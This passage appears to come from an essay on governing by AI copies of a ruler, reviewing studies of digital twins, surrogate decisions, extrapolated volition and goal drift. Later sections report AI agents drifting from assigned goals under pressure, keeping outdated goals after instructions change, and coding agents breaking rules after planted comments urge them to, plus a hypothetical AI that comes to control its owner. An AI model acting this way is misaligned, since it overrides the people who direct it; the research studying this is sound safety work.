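People's choices about how to divide money, made two weeks apart, differed by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the group's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The copies' errors in the late-2026 tests ranged from 0.27 to 0.29, and neither interviews nor surveys reduced them. A copy given two hours of a person's conversation therefore predicted that person's choices no better than the group average did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may bring out the values people express without capturing how they act on them when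 money or reputation is at stake.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, tested how well copies judge other people. They used video calls between strangers, who each rated afterwards how much they liked the other. They built copies of 710 people from those people's other calls, gave each copy the transcript of a call it had not seen, and asked for a rating. The copies' ratings identified which of the two people had liked the other more in 53 to 54 per cent of pairs, about what chance would give. The copies also gave lower ratings, averaging about 4.4 out of 7, compared with 6 from the people themselves.

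Telling a copy its original's average past rating corrected the harshness. But the copy then relied so heavily on that number that, when it was given another person's average instead, its ratings lost nearly all their correlation with the original's. Training the copies to sound more like their originals did not improve their predictions in the planned test, and made them worse in a later exploratory one. The copies ran on a fairly small open model, so a larger one might do better. Still, the result gives a ruler no reason to expect better judgement from a copy that sounds more like them.

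### Friends in a chat room

Making a copy sound convincingly like the person is easier. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, created the Personal Imitation Game, in which a player chats by text with two hidden people and has up to ten minutes to decide which is a particular friend. They made an AI copy of one man, the lead author, from a personality test, his own account of his life and writing style, and about 434,000 messages spanning more than ten years.

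Twenty of his friends took part. Players chose the copy over a friend imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the author over the copy in 13 of 20.

With so few rounds, neither result is reliably different from chance, and neither shows that the copy is as convincing as the man. Thirteen out of 20 is compatible with friends recognising him anywhere from 43 to 82 per cent of the time. People were not much better at the game when all the players were human, identifying the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds. If friends can barely tell two people apart in a ten-minute chat about rescuing an elephant from a skyscraper, their failure to spot a copy is weak evidence that the copy is faithful.

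The friends' comments are more useful. Most of those who mistook the copy for the author cited its writing style, while others found the style overdone, with too many emojis. One friend called the supposed author incompetent and got no reaction, although the real man "would've pushed back". The copy's instructions to stay on topic may explain its mildness. It also ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model by late 2026. A ruler's copy with the same fault would give way to petitioners the ruler would refuse.

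### How well relatives do

Humans also find it hard to predict what another person would choose. When a patient is too ill to decide, doctors often ask a relative to make the choice that the patient would have made. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) draws on 16 studies in which 2,595 pairs of patients and stand-ins answered separately about imaginary emergencies. The stand-ins correctly predicted the patient's choice about 68 per cent of the time. Stand-ins chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those the law would appoint, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy.

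A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reports a median agreement of 71 per cent. It includes a small study in which earlier discussion was associated with better predictions, so whether discussion helps remains unsettled.

Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a rule that ignores the patient's character and predicts that people want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and the stand-ins were right in 78.4 per cent of the same cases, which were probably easier than most. Knowing the patient personally gave the stand-ins no advantage over a rule about what most Americans want.

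Human stand-ins, like AI copies, can score well when most people give the same answer. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients and their stand-ins considered a hypothetical stroke, and 96 per cent of the pairs agreed on whether to use a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, and the stand-ins identified only one of the five who did not.

Statisticians correct for chance agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Patients and stand-ins each said yes 97.5 per cent of the time, so they would have agreed in 95.1 per cent of cases by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.960 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18.

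Statistical models now predict patients' treatment preferences about as well as relatives do. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes models trained on data from 1,811 Swiss people. They predicted with up to 70.6 per cent accuracy whether a person would want resuscitation, and did better than the person's partner. A trusted minister would therefore not necessarily predict a ruler's wishes better than a copy would.

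### The ruler's unusual decisions

On many petitions, nearly everyone would decide as the ruler does. If a village is starving and there is grain to send, copies will agree with the ruler to send it, but so will any sensible official. Likeness to the ruler is useful only when the ruler would decide differently from most people, and present copies are worst at capturing those differences.

The squared-loss model gives a rough estimate of the problem's size. Suppose agents decide every petition as the average person would, with a loss to the ruler of 1 unit per petition, or 999,000 in all. A copy that explains a share R² of the ruler's deviations from the average can at best reduce the loss to 1 − R² per petition. On Twin-2K-500, R² was about 0.05, which would leave a total loss of about 946,000. A copy with all of the ruler's stable views would have an R² of 0.61 and leave a loss of about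 388,000, due to the ruler's own inconsistency.

The errors would not cancel out either, because 10,000 copies running on the same model would err in the same direction. Copies of an unusually generous ruler will tend to be closer to ordinary in their generosity, which hurts the villages, though the same tendency protects them if the ruler is unusually cruel. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in copies made from Facebook posts, which did better on people near the middle of a personality scale than on people at its ends, though the models were old.

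### What better records could add

A ruler would leave much more evidence than the people in these studies, who spent about two and a half hours answering the Twin-2K-500 questions. The ruler's record would span decades of decisions, often with the facts of the case and the reasons. Where a new petition closely resembles an old one, the old decision is like an earlier answer to the same question, and such answers recovered 58 per cent of the question-specific part.

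Existing records also contain more information than language models have used. Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the records behind the Twin-2K-500 copies, together with other people's answers to each test question. This model explained 15.35 per cent of the variance in people's deviations, compared with 5.28 per cent for the copies. It had the advantage of those extra answers, but the result suggests that better methods could get more from the same records.

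Copies may match their originals best on policy questions. On ten questions about people's own support for policies, copies recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 points of question-specific variance, or about a quarter. On the other questions they recovered 0.4 of 49.7, less than 1 per cent. This is encouraging, since a ruler mostly decides policy, but it may not hold for every kind of policy. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political questions than on other questions.

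Newer models have made copies more faithful, but unevenly. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) asked models to pick which of four replies a particular person or fictional character had given. GPT-3.5 was right 47.5 per cent of the time, GPT-5 71.2 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 76.2 per cent. On a subset of questions that people also attempted, GPT-5 scored 60 per cent and the human judges' majority vote scored 66 per cent.

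Copies of survey respondents have gained much less from newer models. In the 19 new studies, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1. Park and colleagues' copies, when built from the interview alone, matched 68.9 per cent of answers in the original tests and 69.4 per cent with Claude Opus 5.5. This comparison is rough because people's own measured consistency also changed between the two versions. One possible reason for the small gains is the further training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a benchmark on which such training made models from several families match human behaviour less well.

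A larger archive may not help much either, unless it contains something relevant to the case. When Park and colleagues removed 80 per cent of each interview at random, the match fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Di Cursi and colleagues found that giving a model more of a person's posts did not reliably reduce its errors.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects to using copies at all. She writes about AI models trained on a patient's messages and other records to predict which treatment the patient would want. If the records reveal the patient's wishes, doctors can read the records themselves and don't need the model. Otherwise, the model produces a plausible answer that at best reflects what people in general want.

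The objection is weaker for a ruler, who has 999,000 petitions to delegate and no time to search an archive for each. It also doesn't cover cases where the records don't state the answer but contain evidence for it, as the interviews did for about four survey questions in ten. None of the copies in these studies was built from an official's recorded decisions, so the studies don't show how often a ruler's archive would contain such evidence. Where it contained neither a precedent nor evidence for an answer, a copy would be guessing, and would probably guess what most people would do.

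## Which of the ruler's wishes a copy should carry out

Studies of copies compare a copy's answer with the one answer given by the person it models. But a ruler may have several answers to the same petition, depending on what counts as the ruler's wish. A copy that predicted all of them perfectly would still have to choose which to act on.

### One petition and four rulings

A flood has destroyed a village's harvest, and the village asks for grain. A week ago, the ruler was angry that several villages had inflated their claims and ordered that no village receive more than 10 sacks this winter. But the tax office had merged two neighbouring villages into this one last spring. The ruler had forgotten the merger and meant 10 sacks for each of the original villages. The ruler has imposed limits in anger before and withdrawn them within days. For twenty years, the ruler has given flooded villages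 20 sacks each.

The ruler doesn't know that a dam built to water the palace gardens caused the flood. The ruler is proud of the dam and would dismiss any talk of removing it, but would probably want it gone after reading the surveys and living in the village for a month.

| What the copy follows | Question it answers | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Literal order | What did the ruler say? | 10 sacks |
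| Intended meaning | What did the ruler mean by it? | 20 sacks |
| Settled preferences | What does the ruler steadily want, across moods and years? | 40 sacks |
| Extrapolated values | What would the ruler want after learning more and reflecting longer? | 40 sacks, and the dam comes down |

A perfect model of the ruler predicts every row of the table but does not show which row a copy should follow. This choice did not appear in the squared-loss model of delegation because that model defined the right decision as the one the ruler would make after seeing all the facts. If a copy sends 40 sacks, its error is zero measured against the ruler's settled preferences and 30 sacks measured against the order.

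### From obeying orders to improving the owner

Joe Rogero, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an agent with enough power can't safely stop before the last row. His *A conversation on concentration of power* (2026) is a dialogue between Norm, who fears that someone will rule the world through a superintelligent AI, and Joe, who doubts that the owner of such an AI would get what he wanted. Their example is an AI that serves Elon Musk.

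Norm first imagines an AI that does what its owner says. If the owner tells it to make Mars habitable, it can take the materials it needs from nearby Earth. The owner could add that it must leave people enough to live comfortably, but then the AI has to decide how much is enough. However long the instructions get, they leave some decisions like this to the AI.

Norm next has the AI follow what the owner means. The AI must then work out whether it may cut down all or half of California's redwoods to make room for solar panels, and whether it must wait for permits. Asking the owner about every such case would take an enormous amount of time, so the AI has to predict his answers, including his horror at things he wouldn't think to forbid until he saw them. His answers also depend on how the AI puts the question. Likewise, a ruler might agree that no village should flood for the sake of a garden,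 then agree an hour later, when asked differently, that the palace must keep its water.

The owner may also change for the worse, and the AI then has to choose between his earlier wishes and his present ones. Norm would follow the earlier wishes, because the owner might agree, in the right frame of mind, that he was at his best then. Joe answers that the AI can choose which frame of mind to put him in. A superintelligence could talk its owner into a great deal, and it can't avoid influencing him even if it only asks questions, since every conversation changes him slightly.

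Joe supposes that the owner gets drunk and orders the AI to reach Mars as fast as possible, whatever happens to the redwoods. The AI knows he will regret the order in the morning, and obeying would destroy something he values. An AI that obeys him in any state also has a reason to keep him in states where he asks for easy things, and Joe expects it to end up controlling him. To avoid this, the AI must care about what sort of person the owner would want to become. Norm recognises this as Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition, applied to a single person.

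Joe doesn't think this would make the owner's rule good. If the owner's ideal self is narcissistic and mean, the AI builds a world that such a person enjoys. An average person might do less harm, since most people care about their friends and family, who care about others in turn. A few people would, on reflection, insist that the AI give everyone equal weight, but Joe warns against counting on getting one of them. The proposal for rule by copies assumes a ruler much like these few.

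### Extrapolating one person's values

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this want his volition. For harder questions, a person's volition is what they would wish if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wished they were.

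People can reverse a decision when they become more like the person they wish to be. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people, but in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

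The same reasoning could help with a ruler who distrusts petitions written in a minority language. If the distrust is habitual, copies that follow the ruler's orders, meaning or settled preferences will all reproduce it. Copies that follow extrapolated values will drop it if the ruler also believes everyone deserves a fair hearing and would, on reflection, favour that belief over the distrust. If the ruler would favour the distrust, these copies will keep applying it, with better arguments. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, allows the extrapolation to include greater self-control but notes that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

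Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. Fred would agree at once about the diamond, so the distance is short, whereas the ruler would need a month in the village to agree about the dam. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain whether or not they were given a banana.

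He meant the method for all of humanity, with the AI acting where people's extrapolated wishes agree. According to Arbital, people who extrapolate only themselves and their friends are "being jerks to everyone else". His formula extrapolates people as if they had "grown up farther together", because he didn't want to extrapolate the person someone would become alone in a padded cell. If one person in eight billion still reflects their way to a bizarre conclusion, the others' disagreement counters it. Much of this protection disappears when the method covers only a ruler, because nobody else's extrapolated wishes count against the ruler's.

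### A ruler in an imaginary room

Yudkowsky didn't say how to compute anyone's volition. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered a precise definition of one person's volition. Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's term for defining an AI's goal through a process that would work out what is good, so nobody has to specify it in advance.

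Christiano's process begins with a mathematical model of a person, fitted to recordings of the person's brain. He imagines this model in a room with unlimited computing power and all the time it needs. The modelled person eventually decides how to score what happens in the real world, and the AI tries to get the highest score. The AI can reason about what the person would decide without anyone running the process, much as a mathematician can prove things about a calculation too long to carry out. Christiano thought this was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that it would not obviously lead to disaster, but he didn't consider it an adequate way to control AI.

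If the room takes no input from the AI, the AI can't steer the person inside the way it could steer the owner in Rogero's dialogue. But a sealed room is close to Yudkowsky's padded cell. In the online discussion *Formalizing value extrapolation*, one commenter expected that a person shut in a room with a moral question would become resentful, might be mentally ill after ten years, and would answer wrongly out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power would first make the place extremely pleasant and fill it with company, such as emulations of themselves or other people.

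Another commenter thought this far too hard for one person, who would have to create and organise a society while keeping everyone's values, including their own, from drifting. Small early choices about the room might change every later choice. Christiano himself pointed out that people who discovered they were hypothetical might change their minds about how much hypothetical people matter.

A copy deciding on a petition would also have to guess what conclusion would be reached in the room, and a correct definition of the ruler's considered values may not help it do so. One commenter imagined replacing the brain recordings with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover the original data. The definition would still pick out the same person, but the AI could not work out from it that the person objects to torture. Similarly, a copy might have a flawless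 definition of the ruler's values and no idea what they imply about the dam.

### Whether reflection has one endpoint

A ruler who sets aside ten years to reflect could end up with different values depending on what they see first, even if they eventually learn all the same facts. If they spend the first year in flooded villages, they may come to see the treasury as existing to help those villages. If they spend it with the treasury's accounts, they may come to see floods as one cost among many. In either case, they interpret what they learn later in light of what they already believe.

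The builders need a standard of good reflection to judge which copies reflected properly. If they base it on the ruler's present opinions, it will keep any mistakes in those opinions. They could instead base it on the ruler's opinions after reflection, but then they must already know which reflection to trust.

Yudkowsky expected different versions of Fred to reach different conclusions, and wanted a young AI to stop or call a programmer when the results were too scattered. Arbital recommends acting where extrapolated wishes agree and leaving the rest alone, so that the AI protects people's lives but doesn't interfere with their pizza toppings. The ruler's builders could apply this to the ruler's possible selves. If they modelled a hundred ways the ruler might reflect, and 97 of the resulting selves would feed a starving village but only 55 would remove the dam, the copies would feed the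 village and leave the dam in place.

Someone still has to choose the hundred ways. If the results look wrong, the builders will be tempted to choose again. Arbital warns that after a dozen tries, the definition that finally passes is probably the first whose remaining flaws are hidden.

Even if all hundred selves agreed, the present ruler might reject their conclusion. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the year 2000. Most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. Giving such people a veto could block moral progress, but without any veto nobody could stop an extrapolation that had gone wrong. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, but the obvious judge for the dam is the ruler, who will say no.

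The essayist Bentham's Bulldog would hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. He thinks this would be much better than locking in present values. Such an AI might well remove the dam, but it would be acting on arguments that persuaded it, whether or not they would have persuaded the ruler, and it would resemble the ruler less as its values changed.

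### Stopping before full extrapolation

Rogero's dialogue shows that an agent has to use judgement even to follow an order, but that doesn't mean every agent must do what its owner's ideal self would want. Joe grants that an agent in between could probably exist, but thinks it would be very hard to build one on purpose.

His case is strongest for a superintelligence with an open-ended task. Making Mars habitable involves countless decisions that no order could cover, far more than answering a hundred petitions for grain. A copy no cleverer than the ruler would also be less able than a superintelligence to talk the ruler into things. Even Arbital, which describes extrapolated volition as the ideal for an AI that people can align perfectly, calls it much too hard for a first attempt and recommends starting with an AI that performs limited tasks.

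Yudkowsky argues that a person helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, and should accept the friend's decision if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees. His reasons are that people extrapolate unreliably and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. He thought superintelligent AI needed different precautions. Present copies are much more like the unreliable human helper than like a superintelligence, since they capture so little of what is distinctive in a person's views.

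Under the friend's rule, the copy sends 20 sacks immediately, because the ruler would readily agree that the limit applied to each of the merged villages. Before sending the other 20, it asks whether the limit still stands. It reports the dam's effects but leaves the dam alone.

Questions from the copies take up the ruler's time, so the ruler would have to answer for whole groups of cases at once, such as all merged villages. A copy can also influence the answer by how it words a question. It could therefore ask some questions in two opposite wordings. If the answers conflict, the ruler has no stable view, and the copy could follow the order as given.

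A rule that the agent must wait three days, and the owner must repeat the order, before the agent does anything irreversible would save the redwoods from the drunken order. The agent could follow this rule without any idea of the owner's best self.

Yudkowsky also suggests that a person's distant future selves should have much more power to stop an action than to start one. An 80 per cent chance that they would treasure cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now understand, would be a good reason to keep people from destroying it but a poor reason to fill people's lives with it. On this principle, a copy could delay an order to raise the dam but could not demolish the dam. The principle suits cases where waiting is safe, but stopping a shipment of grain to a starving village may be more dangerous than letting it proceed.

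These are workable places to stop while the ruler is sober, in good health and able to answer questions.

### Earlier and later selves

Sometimes a copy can ask the ruler, but the answer contradicts an earlier one. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man who asks as a corrupted later self.

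In middle age, Parfit's Russian asks his wife to go against a promise she made him when he was young. If he is the same person who received the promise, he can release her from it. Parfit suggests that she may reasonably see him as a different self, in which case only the young man could release her, and the young man no longer exists. A ruler with copies could go further by giving the veto to a copy saved at thirty, which could then refuse the ruler at fifty.

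In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens, and tells them to bind him tighter if he begs for release. His case is easier because the spell passes, and he objects to being tied only while he hears the song. In a Ulysses contract, a psychiatric patient agrees while well to treatment that they expect to refuse when ill. Dutch law gives such agreements legal force and requires them to state when they apply and how long the treatment may last.

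A ruler who gives an order while drunk is like Ulysses asking to be untied when he hears the Sirens, since the ruler will regret the order in the morning. A ruler who has slowly become more cautious about giving away land is closer to Parfit's Russian nobleman. This ruler will not later thank the copies for refusing the new orders, and may have learned something the younger ruler didn't know. The copies therefore need evidence of impairment other than the change of mind itself, such as an inability to remember or weigh the relevant facts. Similarly, English law does not treat patients as lacking capacity merely because they make an unwise decision.

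How often this problem arises depends on how much people's values change. A promise about one's own estate is a weak model for government. By long-standing British doctrine, no Parliament can bind its successors, partly because later voters have to live under the laws. The copies' best reason for refusing to let the older ruler take back land from the peasants would be what the peasants would lose, and that reason would hold whatever the ruler had wanted at thirty.

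### When the ruler can no longer answer

Under the doctrine of substituted judgement, relatives try to choose what an incapacitated patient would have chosen. In 1977 the highest court in Massachusetts extended the doctrine to Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukaemia who had never been able to make such a choice because of a profound intellectual disability. The court asked what he would decide if he were competent but took his own incompetence into account, and it approved withholding chemotherapy. Four years later, New York's highest court rejected this kind of question in a similar case, repeating an expert's remark that it was like asking whether it would be winter if it snowed all summer.

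A ruler's wishes are much easier to predict if the ruler falls into a coma after decades of recorded decisions, but the authority to act on those predictions is harder to justify. The doctrine of substituted judgement rests on a patient's right to decide what happens to their own body, whereas a petition for grain concerns other people's lives. Copies may be the best evidence of what the ruler would have decided, but the doctrine does not establish that this decision should still govern the villages.

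Death makes the same problem permanent. In common-law countries an agent's authority ordinarily ends when the principal dies, although a will or a trust can still control the dead person's property. Emulations of the ruler would do all their work after the ruler's death, because scanning the brain destroys it. Behavioural copies could also keep working then, but nobody could ask the ruler whether they had handled a new kind of case correctly.

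Courts have long had to apply instructions written for circumstances that later changed. When a charitable purpose becomes impossible, the doctrine of cy-près (from the Norman French for "as near as possible") lets a court choose a similar one. Francis Jackson of Boston, who died in 1861, left money to turn public opinion against slavery. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery four years later, and in 1867 a Massachusetts court redirected the money to educating people who had been freed. The new use went beyond Jackson's words but stayed close to his aim.

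Courts are more reluctant to improve on a donor's wishes. Beryl Buck left a fortune in oil shares to help the needy and serve other charitable purposes in Marin County, one of the richest counties in California. The shares rose greatly in value, and the foundation in charge asked to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. In 1986 a court refused because the money could still do good in Marin, even if it could do more elsewhere. The court did not let the foundation act on what Buck might have wanted after enough reflection.

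In both cases the people holding the money had to ask a court before they could depart from the donor's instructions. A dead ruler's copies would hold supreme power, so they would interpret and carry out the ruler's wishes with no court above them. If the ruler accepts the ordinary law of agency, the copies' authority would end when the ruler dies. A ruler who wants them to continue should at least say which of the four kinds of wish they should follow, and who may overrule them when the villages have changed.

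## How the ruler and the copies come to differ over time

Premise 3 requires the match between the ruler and the copies to last, but a copy that judges exactly as the ruler does on its first day at work may judge differently a year later. Drift is a change over time in the values or judgements of the ruler, a copy, or both, so that they no longer match. Suppose that at first the ruler and all the copies would send a flooded village 40 sacks of grain. Their judgements can later diverge in four ways.

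| What changes | What happens to the next flooded village | What resetting the copies does |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler, but not the copies | The ruler, now more generous, would send 45 sacks, but the copies send 40 | Nothing, because the saved state is just as out of date |
| The copies, but not the ruler | After catching many false claims, the copies grow suspicious and send 30 | Brings them back to 40 |
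| The copies, in different directions | Two villages with the same losses get 40 and 30 from different copies | Makes the copies agree again |
| The world | A new railway brings cheap grain, so the ruler would send 15, but the copies send 40 | Erases whatever the copies had learned about the railway |

A reset returns a copy to an earlier saved state and discards its later changes. This removes a copy's growing suspicion of villagers, along with anything useful it has learned about the railway since that state was saved.

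Even telling the copies about the railway may not be enough. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) examines AI agents that act on an old fact even when the updated one is in the text in front of them. How often this happens is uncertain, because AI judges from different model families agreed only modestly on which failures were of this kind (a kappa of 0.37).

### How much people change, and how little they expect to

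Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 either how much they had changed in the past ten years or how much they would change in the next ten. They compared, for example, the change that 30-year-olds expected by the age of 40 with the change that 40-year-olds remembered since the age of 30. People remembered more change than those ten years younger expected. This was true of personality, ten basic values such as success and security, and preferences such as a favourite hobby or food. For values, the gap shrank with age but remained among people over 50.

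People might remember their past selves as more different than they were. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the evidence relied on such memories rather than on measured change. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly answered this for personality, using 3,808 Americans who took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a measure of agreement where 1 means that nobody changed, the score was 0.52 between the two tests, 0.51 between remembered and present personality, and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. This suggests that people remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little.

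The comparison makes the memories look slightly more accurate than they were. The Americans took two tests years apart, so their score of 0.52 includes ordinary day-to-day inconsistency, whereas the others rated their present and past selves in one sitting. Real change over ten years was probably smaller than 0.52 suggests. Quoidbach and colleagues also had no measured change in values to compare with, and the ruler's values matter more to the villages than the ruler's sociability.

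Later work suggests the illusion is less universal. In Guo and Spina's *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* (2019), British students remembered their personality changing by 1.75 points on a seven-point scale over the past ten years and expected it to change by 1.05 over the next ten. Chinese students in Macau remembered a change of 1.20 points and expected 1.17. The students were about 20, so they were comparing themselves with who they were at about 10, and Guo and Spina did not follow them to check their predictions.

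People who expect to change less than they remember changing may also be right. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults under 40 thought they had become more open and outgoing but did not expect this to continue. On average, people stop changing in these ways as they enter adulthood.

The newest evidence still suggests that people underestimate how much personality changes. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. The respondents rated the five main personality traits as more stable than nearly everything else. Wright and colleagues then analysed eight long-running surveys covering 166,971 people in four countries, and found that these traits change about as much as income, health and life satisfaction,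 and often more. These results are averages, in which one person becoming kinder can cancel out another becoming harsher, so a particular ruler may change more than the averages do.

Deciding petitions can change the preferences of the person who decides them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reviews evidence that making a choice alters people's preferences, mostly when those preferences were weak or uncertain. A ruler with no settled view on fishing rights may acquire one by deciding the first case. If copies learn in the same way, two copies could settle into opposite views because one first heard a case involving a poor fisherman and the other a case involving a greedy one.

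Economists have found a similar bias, called projection bias, in people's predictions about their tastes. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well AI assistants keep up with a user's changing preferences, lists it among the reasons that such preferences are hard to forecast. A ruler aged forty is therefore likely to overestimate how long a copy made at that age will remain accurate.

### Drift in AI agents

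People take years to change, but an AI agent can depart from its instructions in one long session. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of an imaginary investment fund and gave each a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies the fund owned. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agents received news of rivals' success and emails from unhappy investors. These messages all pushed the agent towards profit without ordering it to change its goal. In other runs, the agent's goal was profit and the messages pushed it towards cutting emissions.

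The drift score measures how far pressure reduces the share of the budget that an agent invests according to its goal. An agent that invests 80 per cent correctly when left alone and 60 per cent under pressure scores 0.2. Four models given a plain statement of their goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was to make profits. Telling them that this was their "one and only goal" removed nearly all the drift.

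That instruction was not enough in a harder test, where the agent first pursued profit to build up the fund and then had to return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted badly after 16 quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money in the wrong companies in 240 runs, some with 64 quarters of profit-seeking. In the hardest runs, though, it was slow to sell a few old holdings. Most agents were worse at selling old holdings than at buying the right new ones. Similarly, if a ruler halves grain grants during a shortage, the copies might afterwards give new petitioners the full amount but leave the earlier grants at half.

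To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with one token (a word or piece of a word) repeated to the same length, and most agents drifted much less. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random text, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents imitate their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

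*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When told to maximise profit, these models showed practically no drift in 30 quarters of pressure. Menon and colleagues then had the models take over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, and continue from its full history. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Some models recognised the right goal but failed to return to it completely, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered reliably. After a longer history that included a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered reliably.

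A new copy that takes over an old copy's case files could inherit the old copy's drift, even if the new one started out perfectly faithful. The danger depends on the task. When Menon and colleagues had agents rank patients in an emergency room, most models recovered after the handover. They suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a portfolio. By that reasoning, a copy could more safely rank this week's petitions than revise ten years of land grants.

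Menon and colleagues also rewrote an agent's standing instructions partway through, as a ruler might after a change of mind. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. Claude usually switched to the new goal when it could reason step by step before acting, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably.

More explicit instructions helped GPT-5 mini a good deal but most other models little. A model's obedience was also a poor predictor of whether it would drift. Qwen3-235B mostly followed its standing instructions when a user contradicted them, yet it readily inherited drift, while the Gemini models usually sided with the user but often resisted drift better. A ruler therefore learns little about whether copies will drift by checking that they put the ruler's orders above a petitioner's demands.

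### The pull of the underlying model

Agents can drift more readily towards one value than another. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule that favoured one value over another, then set them 12 programming tasks. Some agents had to put speed before security, and others had to do the reverse. The code contained comments, supposedly from colleagues or auditors, urging the agents to break the rule.

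GPT-5 mini obeyed the rule favouring speed at first, but by step 9 it broke the rule in every run. It drifted little when the rule favoured security. When the rule required personal data to stay identifiable, GPT-5 mini went from never breaking it to almost always breaking it after seeing comments about privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy under pressure, while Grok Code Fast 1 moved away from privacy in its own tests. Both mostly kept to the rule favouring speed. Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents drift most easily towards values they already hold strongly from training, though the researchers tested only three pairs of values, all related to safety.

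Suppose the ruler wants the names of all grain recipients posted in the village square so that neighbours can report cheats. A copy built on a model with a bias towards privacy might post the names in January but stop by March, after enough villagers have complained. The ruler could not detect this change by comparing the copies, because they all run on the same model.

### Drift in real working sessions

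The trading and coding experiments deliberately put agents under pressure, whereas Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, looked for drift in 57 real sessions with coding agents, donated by 29 people. They copied a session at various points and asked the copied agent an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language. A model that normally says it has no preferences might name Python and explain why. They compared each answer with the same model's answer after meaningless filler of equal length, and scored both from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched the usual manner of an AI assistant.

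In one session of 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models shifted by at least 0.30 points. Across all 57 sessions, the shift appeared within the first tenth of the session and then declined slightly. Text from another session, or the same session shuffled, had a similar effect, so the presence of real work caused the shift, not a particular sequence of events.

Coding agents periodically replace a long history with a summary to save space, but this did not correct the drift. The average change over 169 such replacements was only −0.03 points. A reminder of about 78 tokens, which stated that the agent was an AI assistant and showed the required answer format, restored the usual manner in nearly every model. Repeating the original instructions worked as well, and on strict formatting tasks, a reminder that didn't mention the assistant's character did too. Ding and colleagues concluded that almost any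 such interruption resets an agent's manner.

The size of the shift is much less certain than its timing. The main AI judge estimated an average shift of 0.165 points across all sessions, but five judges disagreed even about its direction, and their combined estimate was about 1 per cent of the scale. Newer models also vary widely. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

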